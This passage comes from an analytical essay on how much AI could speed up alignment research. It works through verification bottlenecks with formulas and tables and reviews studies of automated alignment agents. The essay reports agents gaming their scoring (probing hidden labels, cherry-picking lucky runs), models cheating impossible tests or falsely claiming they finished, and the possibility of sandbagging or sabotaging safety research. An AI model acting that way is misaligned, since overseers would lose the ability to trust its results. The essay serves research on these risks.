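With a k of 0.48, this trade raises the month's work from what a team of 100 would do in 240 years to what it would do in about 580, even though the raw total of researcher-years falls from 1.6 million to about 310,000. Under the rule, trading copies for speed increases effective labor whenever k is below two thirds. A harsh parallel penalty also makes speed more valuable, which weakens the penalty as an objection to automated research. Each remaining copy would do 119 years of thinking in the month and could finish a 25-year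 problem in about six days.

The trade has practical limits. *AI 2027* puts human thought at 10 words per second, so a copy at 1,425 times that speed would have to produce about 14,000 words per second. The copies also need to sustain one line of research for the equivalent of decades, because a system that loses track of its work after a week gains little from running faster.

### Experiments that take a fixed time

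Faster thinking does not shorten the time a researcher spends waiting for results. If w is the share of a chain that consists of waiting and s is the serial speed, a chain that takes a person 25 years takes:

25 years × ((1 − w)/s + w)

| Share of the 25 years spent waiting | 15 times human speed | 57 times | 1,425 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 5 months | 6 days |
| 1% | 23 months | 8 months | 3 months |
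| 5% | 34 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| 20% | 76 months | 64 months | 60 months |

If waiting takes up 1 percent of the 25 years, it lasts three months, which would use up a three-month window. If it takes up 20 percent, the fastest copies save little more than a year compared with the slowest.

Training runs are the clearest case of work that needs serial time because, as Trammell explains, they consist partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. Alignment researchers who repeat a training run to look for scheming would have to wait for each result before changing the method, and they would wait longer if human supervisors had to read the results.

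*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar limit for AI systems that improve themselves. There may be a minimum time that one generation needs to produce the next, a possibility the paper considers particularly likely. Automation would shorten each generation until it reached that minimum, after which growth would continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate.

Some of the waiting time can be shortened, though. Byrnes predicts that training the brain-like systems he expects will take perhaps a couple of weeks, because nobody would start a year-long run if a few months of engineering could make it much faster. With more compute, researchers can also do part of the serial work in parallel, by running several versions of an experiment at once instead of waiting for one result before choosing the next.

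### Which research agendas divide

Some parts of alignment research resemble a deep, narrow tree of discoveries, in which one slow step holds up everything beyond it. Other parts resemble a wide tree, in which someone with enough compute can find a way around any slow step. Forecasters who disagree about serial limits are often imagining different kinds of tree.

Many people can share research work when they can pursue separate threads without waiting for one another. AI control and experiments on how models behave are mostly like this, because a new team can start a project without knowing much about the others. Work is hard to share when all of it depends on a central problem that nobody understands well enough to break up, as is the case for ontology identification (matching an AI system's internal concepts to the ones people use) and much of the theory of intelligence.

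The division between serial and parallel work can change. Even the proponent of the toy model thinks a large group could study an artificial mind in parallel if researchers first learned to build minds they could understand and good tools for looking inside them. He doubts they will get that far, but if they do, AI copies might be able to share much of the remaining work.

Work that can be divided among many copies may not divide into short tasks. Teams can build many training environments in parallel, for example, but each one may still take a long time. This matters because AI systems can usually do short tasks before long ones. In AI Futures Project's model, a system can replace a company's coding staff once its time horizon reaches 130 years of human work. If alignment research needs the same horizon, the model implies that it will be automated around 2031. An agenda that splits into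 tasks of a few hours would speed up much sooner.

A research agenda that splits easily into parallel tasks can still be a slow way to solve the problem. One way to prevent scheming would be to make a system behave well under every possible attack, which involves endless separate tasks. Another would be to find the parts of the system that encode its goals and protect those. With the same speed-up, the second, narrower approach might succeed much earlier, even if it used fewer AI copies.

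Highly theoretical agendas may get few AI copies even if they are the best approach, because companies are likely to favor work that their staff can see is valuable. Researchers who consider such theory essential therefore have reason to want people working on it before the window opens. At 15 times human speed, a three-month window provides 3.75 years of serial thinking, so four more years of human work beforehand would provide slightly more.

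## How the difficulty of checking results changes the multiplier

Even if AI systems can follow long chains of thought and find rare insights, someone has to determine which of their results are correct before a developer can rely on them. If a person can do that in a few minutes per result, most of the researcher-years that Finnveden counts will be useful. If it takes weeks, or if people often judge wrongly, much of the extra labor will go into results that nobody can safely use. Verification also accounts for much of capabilities research's lead in the ten-area forecast.

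### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by the means people have of evaluating it.

| Kind of research | How people judge a result | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a clear metric improved | Reducing how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks |
| Normal science | They compare it with data, test its predictions or check the mathematics | Testing whether training on insecure code makes a model misaligned in other ways |
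| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Defining agency, describing how a system might deceive its developers, writing a safety case (an argument that a system is safe enough to use) |

Carlsmith is most optimistic about work with a clear metric, because developers can train an AI system directly on the score. He is also fairly optimistic about normal science, since physicists and biologists have made clear progress and usually come to agree on which results hold up. He credits this to constant contact with experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Progress is harder without these, as in neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments. Experimental alignment researchers are unusually well placed, since they can inspect and alter any part of a model, and their experiments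 run at computer speed. Companies also want to automate sciences such as biology, so Carlsmith expects them to work on similar evaluation problems anyway.

He is more doubtful about conceptual research. In philosophy, politics and predictions about the distant future, people have long disagreed and have few ways to settle the matter. Predictions can eventually be checked, but usually too late for the people who had to act on them. His doubts are limited, though, because philosophers often agree on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the answers. AI systems also already seem to him decent at philosophy, and people can give feedback on an argument without waiting for an experiment.

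A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. For example, two teams might publish very different figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger because one team measured something slightly different from what it intended. Repeating both experiments would give the same two figures, so someone has to suspect that a team was wrong about what it measured. Carlsmith replied that his categories concern how people evaluate an idea, not the skill needed to have it. Once someone suggests that an assumption is wrong, experiments can test the suggestion. By the same standard, Einstein's work on relativity was not conceptual research, because others could check it against observations and mathematics.

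Even routine alignment work can involve decisions that are hard to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of an AI red-teaming agent. The agent has to decide which kinds of misbehavior to look for, what situations to create, and how to interpret what the model does. A reviewer who reads only the final failure rate learns little about whether those decisions were good.

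How much this matters depends on how much conceptual research alignment needs. Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual research is almost the only kind that matters and others who think it is nearly irrelevant. He expects the full path to a safe superintelligence to require a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP, meaning AI researchers that are safe and as good as the best human experts, mainly by doing more of today's kind of experimental research. If so, developers could start the window with work they know fairly well how to check.

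### Work that stays at human speed

If people have to do the checking, research can speed up only so far. Let h be the share of the work, measured in human working time without AI, that people still do at their old speed. Let s be the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. Then:

multiplier = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law from computer science. It has the same form as the calculation for research that has to wait for experiments, with human work in place of the waiting. The values in the table are illustrative.

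| Share left to people (h) | AI does the rest 15 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 8.8 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 13.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still do 20 percent of the work, alignment research can go at most five times as fast, however good AI systems become. Similarly, Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that developers would want AI to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks to get a really large increase in research output.

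Conceptual work could make up most of the work left to people even if it is a small part of alignment research. Suppose the research is 40 percent work on metrics, 40 percent experiments and 20 percent conceptual work, and people have to do 1 percent of the metrics work, 10 percent of the experiments and 50 percent of the conceptual work. People then do 14.4 percent of all the research, which limits the multiplier to about 7. If the research were instead half metrics and half experiments, the limit would be about 18.

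This limit can be much stricter than Greenblatt's exponent of 0.6. At a speed-up of 15, a human share of 14.4 percent gives a multiplier of 5.0, and the exponent gives 5.1. At a speed-up of 100, the same human share gives only 6.6, while the exponent gives 15.8. An exponent that looks reasonable at moderate speed-ups could therefore be far too optimistic in a fast takeoff.

The limit also weakens the case for a late pause. With the exponent of 0.6, a three-month pause yields more than three times as much alignment progress at a capabilities multiplier of 100 as at 15. If people have to do 20 percent of the work, and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of 100 instead of 15, progress rises only from 12 months to 14. The AI 2040 roadmap gives a similar reason for not building smarter systems before the pause. It expects that developers will have to hold the systems back until people understand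 the research well enough to be sure it is correct, so smarter systems would not produce more research.

The share of work left to people may be larger than the share researchers now spend on checking. Researchers check much of their own work as they do it, but someone reading an AI system's finished result has to do that checking separately. If this doubled the human work from 20 to 40 percent of the old total, the maximum multiplier would fall from 5 to 2.5.

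Carlsmith points out that human checking doesn't have to delay the research. AI systems could keep working while people evaluate results as they appear and intervene only when they find a problem. This avoids the delay as long as problems are rare. But if reviewers find a serious error in a month-old result, the developer may have to discard much of what the systems have built on it.

### How many results reviewers can read

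A developer can also run short of reviewers:

results checked per year = reviewers × working hours per year ÷ hours per result

For example, 100 reviewers who each work 2,000 hours a year and spend 20 hours on each result can check 10,000 results a year, however many AI copies there are. Once the copies produce that many, adding more only gives the developer a larger set of results to choose from.

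Suppose that each result would have taken a human researcher 500 hours, or a quarter of a working year. The 100 reviewers then check 2,500 researcher-years of work per year, or about 210 per month. By the recalculated figure, Finnveden's cluster would produce 57,500 researcher-years per month, and checking all of it would take 27,600 reviewers. If the 600 people who now work in technical AI safety did nothing but review, they would check 1,250 researcher-years per month, which is about 2 percent of the cluster's output but equals two years of the field's present work.

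Finnveden expected that human supervision might hold research back because there are few supervisors or because each one is slow. Hiring more supervisors helps only with the shortage. If each step in a chain of research needs 20 hours of checking before the next can begin, a reviewer who works 40 hours a week can check two steps a week, or at most 26 in three months, however fast the AI systems are. Several reviewers could share the checking of one step or work in shifts, but each would first have to understand the earlier steps.

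### Errors that reviewers accept

Reviewers also make mistakes. Let q be the share of results that are sound, a the share of sound results that reviewers accept, and b the share of unsound results that they accept by mistake. Among the accepted results, the share that is sound is:

q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

Suppose that 30 percent of 10,000 results are sound, and that reviewers accept 90 percent of the sound results and 30 percent of the unsound ones. They accept 2,700 sound results and 2,100 unsound ones, so only 56 percent of what they accept is sound. The next table varies these illustrative numbers, except that reviewers always accept 90 percent of the sound results. The last column assumes that errors in different results are independent.

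| Results that are sound before review | Unsound results that reviewers accept | Accepted results that are sound | Chance that five accepted results are all sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 82% | 37% |
| 30% | 5% | 89% | 54% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 30% | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 30% | 90% | 30% | 0.2% |

In the last row, reviewers accept unsound work as often as sound work, so their review achieves nothing.

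A second review can help if the second reviewer makes different mistakes. With the original numbers, a second independent review of every accepted result raises the sound share from 56 to 79 percent. But it also takes reviewers' time, so fewer results can be checked. With enough time for 10,000 reviews, the developer would end up with about 1,640 sound results and 430 unsound ones, instead of the 2,700 and 2,100 from single reviews. If both reviewers make the same mistakes, the second review takes the same time and removes no errors.

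Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why people may overlook more errors in AI research than in human research. When developers train a system on human approval, the errors that survive are the ones people tend to miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". People may also hurry their reviews if there is much more research to check.

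In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't depend on this process in alignment, because they might act on a mistaken safety assessment and deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

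A safety assessment can be wrong even if every result behind it is correct within its scope. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each providing evidence that a new system is not scheming. For illustration, suppose a developer starts with a 50 percent probability of scheming and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers bring the probability down to 0.1 percent. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the developer still thinks after reading them that the theory has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the papers provide no evidence when the theory is wrong, the probability of scheming is about 10 percent. Another thousand papers based on the theory would barely reduce it. The developer would have to spend some of its researcher-years testing the theory itself.

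### Why AI systems may be worse at work that is hard to score

These calculations don't establish how good the AI systems are at alignment research. Developers improve AI systems partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. They can score a program automatically by running tests, but they have no comparable test for whether a list of threats is complete or whether an experiment measures honesty. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* lists two advantages of easy verification. It makes progress easier to see, and it lets developers train systems to make more progress. An AI system could therefore be much worse at a conceptual problem than at a coding problem that a person would find equally hard.

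Developers can use human ratings as scores, but this trains the system to please the raters. That works when people can recognize good work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that this is why models write well, but they don't expect the same method to produce good judgment about alignment, where people's own judgment is systematically flawed. The AI 2040 roadmap similarly says that in philosophy, current systems are quite good at producing bad arguments that look valid.

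Even on tasks with clear tests, AI systems sometimes pretend to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports about coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. The testers could count these failures because they knew the tasks had no honest solution, but nobody knows whether an open problem in alignment has one.

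Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. He reports that Claude models have passed the research brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses since Sonnet 3.7, and he expects further small improvements to lead to an automated alignment researcher. He concedes that tasks without clear criteria, such as applying research taste, could become the bottleneck.

Skills learned on scorable tasks may carry over to tasks that are harder to score. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but worries that it would require much more powerful and general systems, which are more likely to scheme. The window might then close before AI systems became good at the alignment work that people most need help with.

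All these problems could arise even with systems that are not working against their developers. A misaligned system might also do poor work on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is harder to sustain when developers can tell good work from bad, because they can train the system until its results improve. In conceptual research, they may be unable to tell whether a system lacks an idea or is withholding it.

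A misaligned system could also sabotage its results. In the formula for errors, this would lower the share of sound results and raise the share of unsound results that reviewers accept, because the system would choose flaws they were unlikely to notice. Carlsmith notes that reviewers in physics and biology have generally not faced much deliberate sabotage, so their good record is weaker evidence here. Excellent work in biology also wouldn't show that a system was doing its best in alignment, since it might sabotage only the research that threatened it. But he finds it plausible that the first AI systems able to match top alignment researchers won't scheme, especially if they arrive soon and resemble the models of 2025. If they don't scheme, developers would face only the ordinary difficulties of training and checking.

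### Whether checking is easier than producing

A common reply to these concerns is that people can recognize a good result much faster than they could have produced it. Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that this holds for academic research, including alignment research. The discussion at his talk brought up cases where checking is harder than producing. For example, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given scribble is your signature. With digital signatures, by contrast, only the holder of a secret key can sign, but anyone can verify the result.

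If Leike is right about alignment, the multiplier could be large, but checking would still limit it. In the earlier example, 500 hours of work take 20 hours to check, so each year of reviewing yields 25 researcher-years of checked research. For 100 reviewers to keep up with Finnveden's cluster, each would have to check 6,900 hours of human work per hour, or three months of work in a little over four minutes.

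Carlsmith considers a related argument that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must also think people could recognize a solution, since people would have to judge their own work along the way. But people usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and they may not have good reason to believe this about an AI system. Alignment researchers also disagree about which of the field's existing work is good.

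Checking what a result leaves out may be no easier than doing the research. The commenter who raised the example of nerve cells pointed out that a person can usually confirm a flaw that an AI system reports in a paper, but if the system reports no flaws, the person has to repeat the search or trust the system.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can do some of the checking by criticizing one another's results, debating them in front of a human judge, or writing proofs that a computer can verify. If this reduced the human work from 20 hours to 2 per result, the 100 reviewers could check 100,000 results a year instead of 10,000. Carlsmith adds that reviewers need only enough help to evaluate research at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence.

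He considers it an open question how far such help can go. He doubts, for example, that a large team of average online crowd workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if AI systems split the job into small parts and debated the difficult points for them. Experts might be in the same position when they review research beyond their own understanding. Finnveden gives a more practical example, in which AI researchers invent new programming languages and write huge programs in them. A person might then have to judge a debate about whether one line in such a program creates a security flaw.

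Even when a question is divided into parts, someone still has to judge each part and combine the answers. One example from Bowkis and colleagues is how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to a different system, which experts may well disagree about. They also think existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine many uncertain answers that could all be wrong for the same reason.

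Formal proofs remove much of this uncertainty, but only about the mathematics. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. People still have to answer the conceptual questions of whether the assumptions describe the real system and whether the mathematical definition of good behavior matches what the developers want.

AI reviewers may miss the same errors as AI authors, particularly if both are copies of one system. A developer could then check ten times as many results without being any surer that the accepted ones are sound.

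### Checking problems in capabilities research

If poor verification also slows capabilities research, alignment research need not fall behind. Carlsmith observes that models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks capabilities researchers give them. A system might also flatter developers by writing a research plan that fits their mistaken ideas about how to build better AI. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve such problems, both in their own research and in areas such as product design and medicine, and alignment researchers could use the solutions.

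Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes do more harm in alignment and the solutions might come too late. Companies might spend most of an intelligence explosion automating AI research, where they have good metrics, and turn to fields such as biology only near the end.

Capabilities researchers can also test their ideas more safely. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute wrote for colleagues, describes a tradeoff between how safe a test is and how directly it measures what people care about. A drug can be tested safely in a petri dish, but the results may reveal little about its effect on patients. Giving it to patients is informative but can kill them. A company that wants an AI system to make money can run a range of tests between these extremes, letting the system trade first with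 pretend money, then with a real account, and finally try to raise the value of a whole company. The later tests carry more financial and legal risk, but the developer would learn something even if the system failed.

Such tests also let people judge research ideas indirectly, by how well the resulting systems perform. The note raises the concern that alignment may have no test that is both safe and fairly direct. Even if training reduced checking errors equally in both fields, capabilities researchers would still have this extra way to find the remaining errors.

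### Turning alignment problems into metrics

When alignment researchers lack a metric, they can sometimes create one. They already measure how often models cheat, flatter users or pretend to share their developers' aims. In research on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, they calculate what share of the performance gap between weak and full supervision a method closes. AI systems can try thousands of ways to improve such a metric, and people need to read few of the failed attempts. The human share of the work could then be close to 1 percent.

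Someone still has to judge whether the metric measures the right thing, because once a system optimizes it, the metric may improve while the property it stands for does not. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of honesty, where a developer might train a system to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. If those tests don't measure honesty reliably, the system learns to predict unreliable results.

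*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that people's hopes for automated alignment partly reflect how well they expect success on measurable goals to carry over to goals that are hard to measure. The size of the step from one system to the next also matters. If capabilities grow gradually, a metric that worked for the last system will probably still be meaningful for the next one, but it might not be after a sudden jump.

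For now, people choose most of the metrics, and AI systems work to improve scores on them. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to eventually propose metrics too, and expect people to find flaws in those metrics harder to spot than flaws in metrics proposed by humans. A flawed metric would affect all the research that depends on it, and more AI labor would raise the score faster without making the next system any safer.

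## What has been measured so far

AI systems already do well on alignment problems that have a metric. In two experiments at Anthropic, they outscored human researchers, although the humans had far fewer chances to test their ideas. Agents did much worse when another team gave them open research questions. In studies of software development, AI increased the amount of code much more than the amount of carefully reviewed or released work. None of these results measures the whole multiplier for alignment research, though each bears on part of it.

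### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising a system smarter than themselves. A small language model labels training data, making many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn the task from those labels. Each method is scored from 0 to 1 by how much of the performance gap between weak and full supervision it closes.

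Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best score was 0.23 on data about which of two chatbot answers is better. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in compute and model access, or $22 per agent-hour. The authors say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them, but they don't report the hours. Their account supports the claim by Leike, one of the authors, that checking research is easier than doing it.

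The study had no human group that ran as many experiments as the agents, and some readers object that people might have matched the agents if they had. Each training run took less than two hours, so 800 agent-hours allowed at least 400 runs. The agents also started from the researchers' baseline code, and Anthropic describes the agents' work as five further days on top of the researchers' seven. A labor multiplier should compare people and AI systems with the same compute, and this experiment doesn't. But two people could hardly have designed and interpreted hundreds of experiments in five days, so at least part of the agents' advantage came from extra labor.

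The agents sometimes exploited the scoring. They could submit answers without limit, which let them learn a correct label by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. They also repeated training from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score best. On a set of math problems, they found that the most common answer was often right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

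The agents' best method also worked on math and coding data, while another worked on math but failed on coding. The researchers then tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved results by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to extract a good enough signal from the larger model, so the method may still be useful. But in a count of researcher-years, the method would get full credit based only on its results with small models.

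### Fixing ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems, with ten failures that include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model.

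The agents worked in a loop:

1. An agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, then chose a method and described it in a short paper.
2. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying the behavior of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

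The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed, averaged so that a method had to improve every benchmark to count. The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

As a comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures.

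| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Five agents per failure | 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety |
| Time | Up to 48 hours per failure | Up to 8 hours to develop an idea |
| Methods | About 150 per failure | 30 across seven failures |
| Test results to learn from | After every method | None |
| Cost per hour | About $4 in model access | $150 |

On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers had up to eight hours each, so the agents were not much faster in elapsed time, but they were much cheaper. Running five agents for 6.4 hours costs about $130 in model access, excluding chips, while the human proposals cost up to $36,000 in total, or about $5,000 per failure.

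Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted one version of an idea and could not improve it. The objection about the number of experiments is therefore stronger here than in the first study. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, the highest score would be about one standard deviation too high.

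Most of the apparent difference in ability between the agents and the human researchers in Anthropic's summary comes from comparing the agents' best work with the average researcher's. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while the methods of six human researchers closed an average of 20 percent. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. That would put the best human proposal at about 65 percent if "20 percent" means percentage points, or about 71 percent if it is relative.

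The gains are probably real. Chen and colleagues also ran Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and did not use its results to choose among methods. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure. It is still uncertain how much better the agents did than people would have with the same number of tests.

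### Whether agents need people to choose the direction

The two experiments gave different results on how much human guidance helps. Wen and colleagues' agents improved much faster when each started from a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described proposing directions as the only meaningful role people had in that research.

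Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own ideas in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. This may be because published research had already given the agents a direction. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on one published technique. When they removed the literature review from a sycophancy run, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent, though each version was run only once. Agents might need more guidance on problems that few people have written about, including many conceptual problems in alignment.

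### How far results on benchmarks carry over

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a developer would do in a window, when AI systems might have to align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent.

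This is stronger evidence of practical value than the earlier test on Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, while Anthropic's own training had to cover much more than these ten failures. The study also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The speed of the tests may also be hard to repeat. Five agents tested about 150 methods in at most two days, or about 30 each. Some failures may appear only when a system works on a task for several days, and an agent could not finish even one such test in two days. Chen and colleagues expect the need for longer tests to slow automated alignment work, possibly more than capabilities work.

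### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a metric. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, so the agents could not look up the answers, and asked people who had written those papers to grade the results. One paper, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle.

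Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model access and additional money for chips. Both papers failed. The personas paper received a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other received a 1.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators on the study expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

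The agents ran into trouble when those ideas did not work. They rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then wrote up the failures as findings. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, but the agents added caveats instead of starting over. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

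This suggests a low multiplier for delegating whole projects and a higher one for delegating parts of them. If engineering takes half of a research project's time, as Kwa assumes coding does, then by Amdahl's law, speeding up only the engineering can at most double the project's speed.

The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected anything. A better test of whether AI systems can check research would also include good papers.

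Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's lead authors are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, but a second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same problems. That agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, leaving little for testing the best one properly.

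The standard was also high, since much human research fails to get into a leading conference. The graders found a few minor results in the agents' work interesting, so a rejected paper is not worthless. But a developer could not count six days of such work as six days of a good researcher's time.

### Code that people write and code that people check

Software companies have more data than alignment teams on what happens when AI systems produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which another person normally reviews before the company accepts it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April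 2026.

Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the authors compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. They consider this an upper bound for what companies can typically expect, because this company had many new code repositories and no limit on AI tool spending.

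The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. These figures can be used to estimate how much checked output grew. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) makes a similar comparison for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub.

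| | Code written | Next stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company studied by He and colleagues | 3.1 times as many pull requests | 2.4 times as many with human review | 1.7 times as many with a written human comment |
| GitHub developers with autonomous coding agents | 2.8 times as many code changes | 1.5 times as many projects | 1.3 times as many releases |

The company's last two figures are approximate because they combine the growth in pull requests with the change in review rates. There were 1.7 times as many commented pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer commented, on average, on only slightly more pull requests than before. Most of the extra work was approved without comment or reviewed by AI.

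He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, so the missing human reviews may have been less necessary than they seemed. However, that share reflects only mistakes that somebody noticed. A software company usually notices serious mistakes when its product breaks, but a mistake in an alignment result might stay hidden until a system is in use.

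Human review has also become less common in some AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users account for it. The rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents.

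Demirer and colleagues attribute the small increase in releases to the human steps in making software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means AI effort is a poor substitute for human effort. The earlier formula for labor and compute can illustrate this, with AI effort in place of labor and human effort in place of compute. If AI effort has a weight of 0.57, 2.8 times as much of it yields 1.3 times the output, as in the data on releases. Even unlimited AI effort would then raise output by only 32 percent, unless people also did more.

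That limit should not be applied directly to alignment research. Building and releasing an app involves different human work from establishing that an AI system is safe, and developers may reorganize that work as they get used to AI. Demirer and colleagues also found no increase in total app use, and MIT Sloan says that downloads and user reviews did not grow to match the new releases. This may be partly because people have little time for new apps. Alignment results compete for reviewers' attention rather than for customers.

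### Estimates from inside Anthropic

AI companies know the most about how much AI speeds up their own research, but most outsiders see only selected figures. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview. If this is a labor multiplier, Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives a progress multiplier of about 2.1.

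The estimate is rough because people have to imagine how much they would have produced without AI. They may also count work they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Someone who uses AI to make ten extra charts has more output, but the research may not be any further along.

Anthropic has also compared people's choice of the next step in a research session with a model's choice. The best model's choice was better than the person's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This is evidence that models' research taste is improving, at least for small decisions. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at a larger decision because they did not recognize that they should abandon a whole line of research.

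The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now holds back work at Anthropic too, and that the company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law.

The poll's median covers research staff in general. To find out whether alignment research keeps pace, a company would need separate figures for alignment researchers and capabilities staff. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether AI raises productivity by different amounts in safety teams and other teams, and they recommend that companies start tracking the difference.

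### Metrics that would separate safety from capabilities

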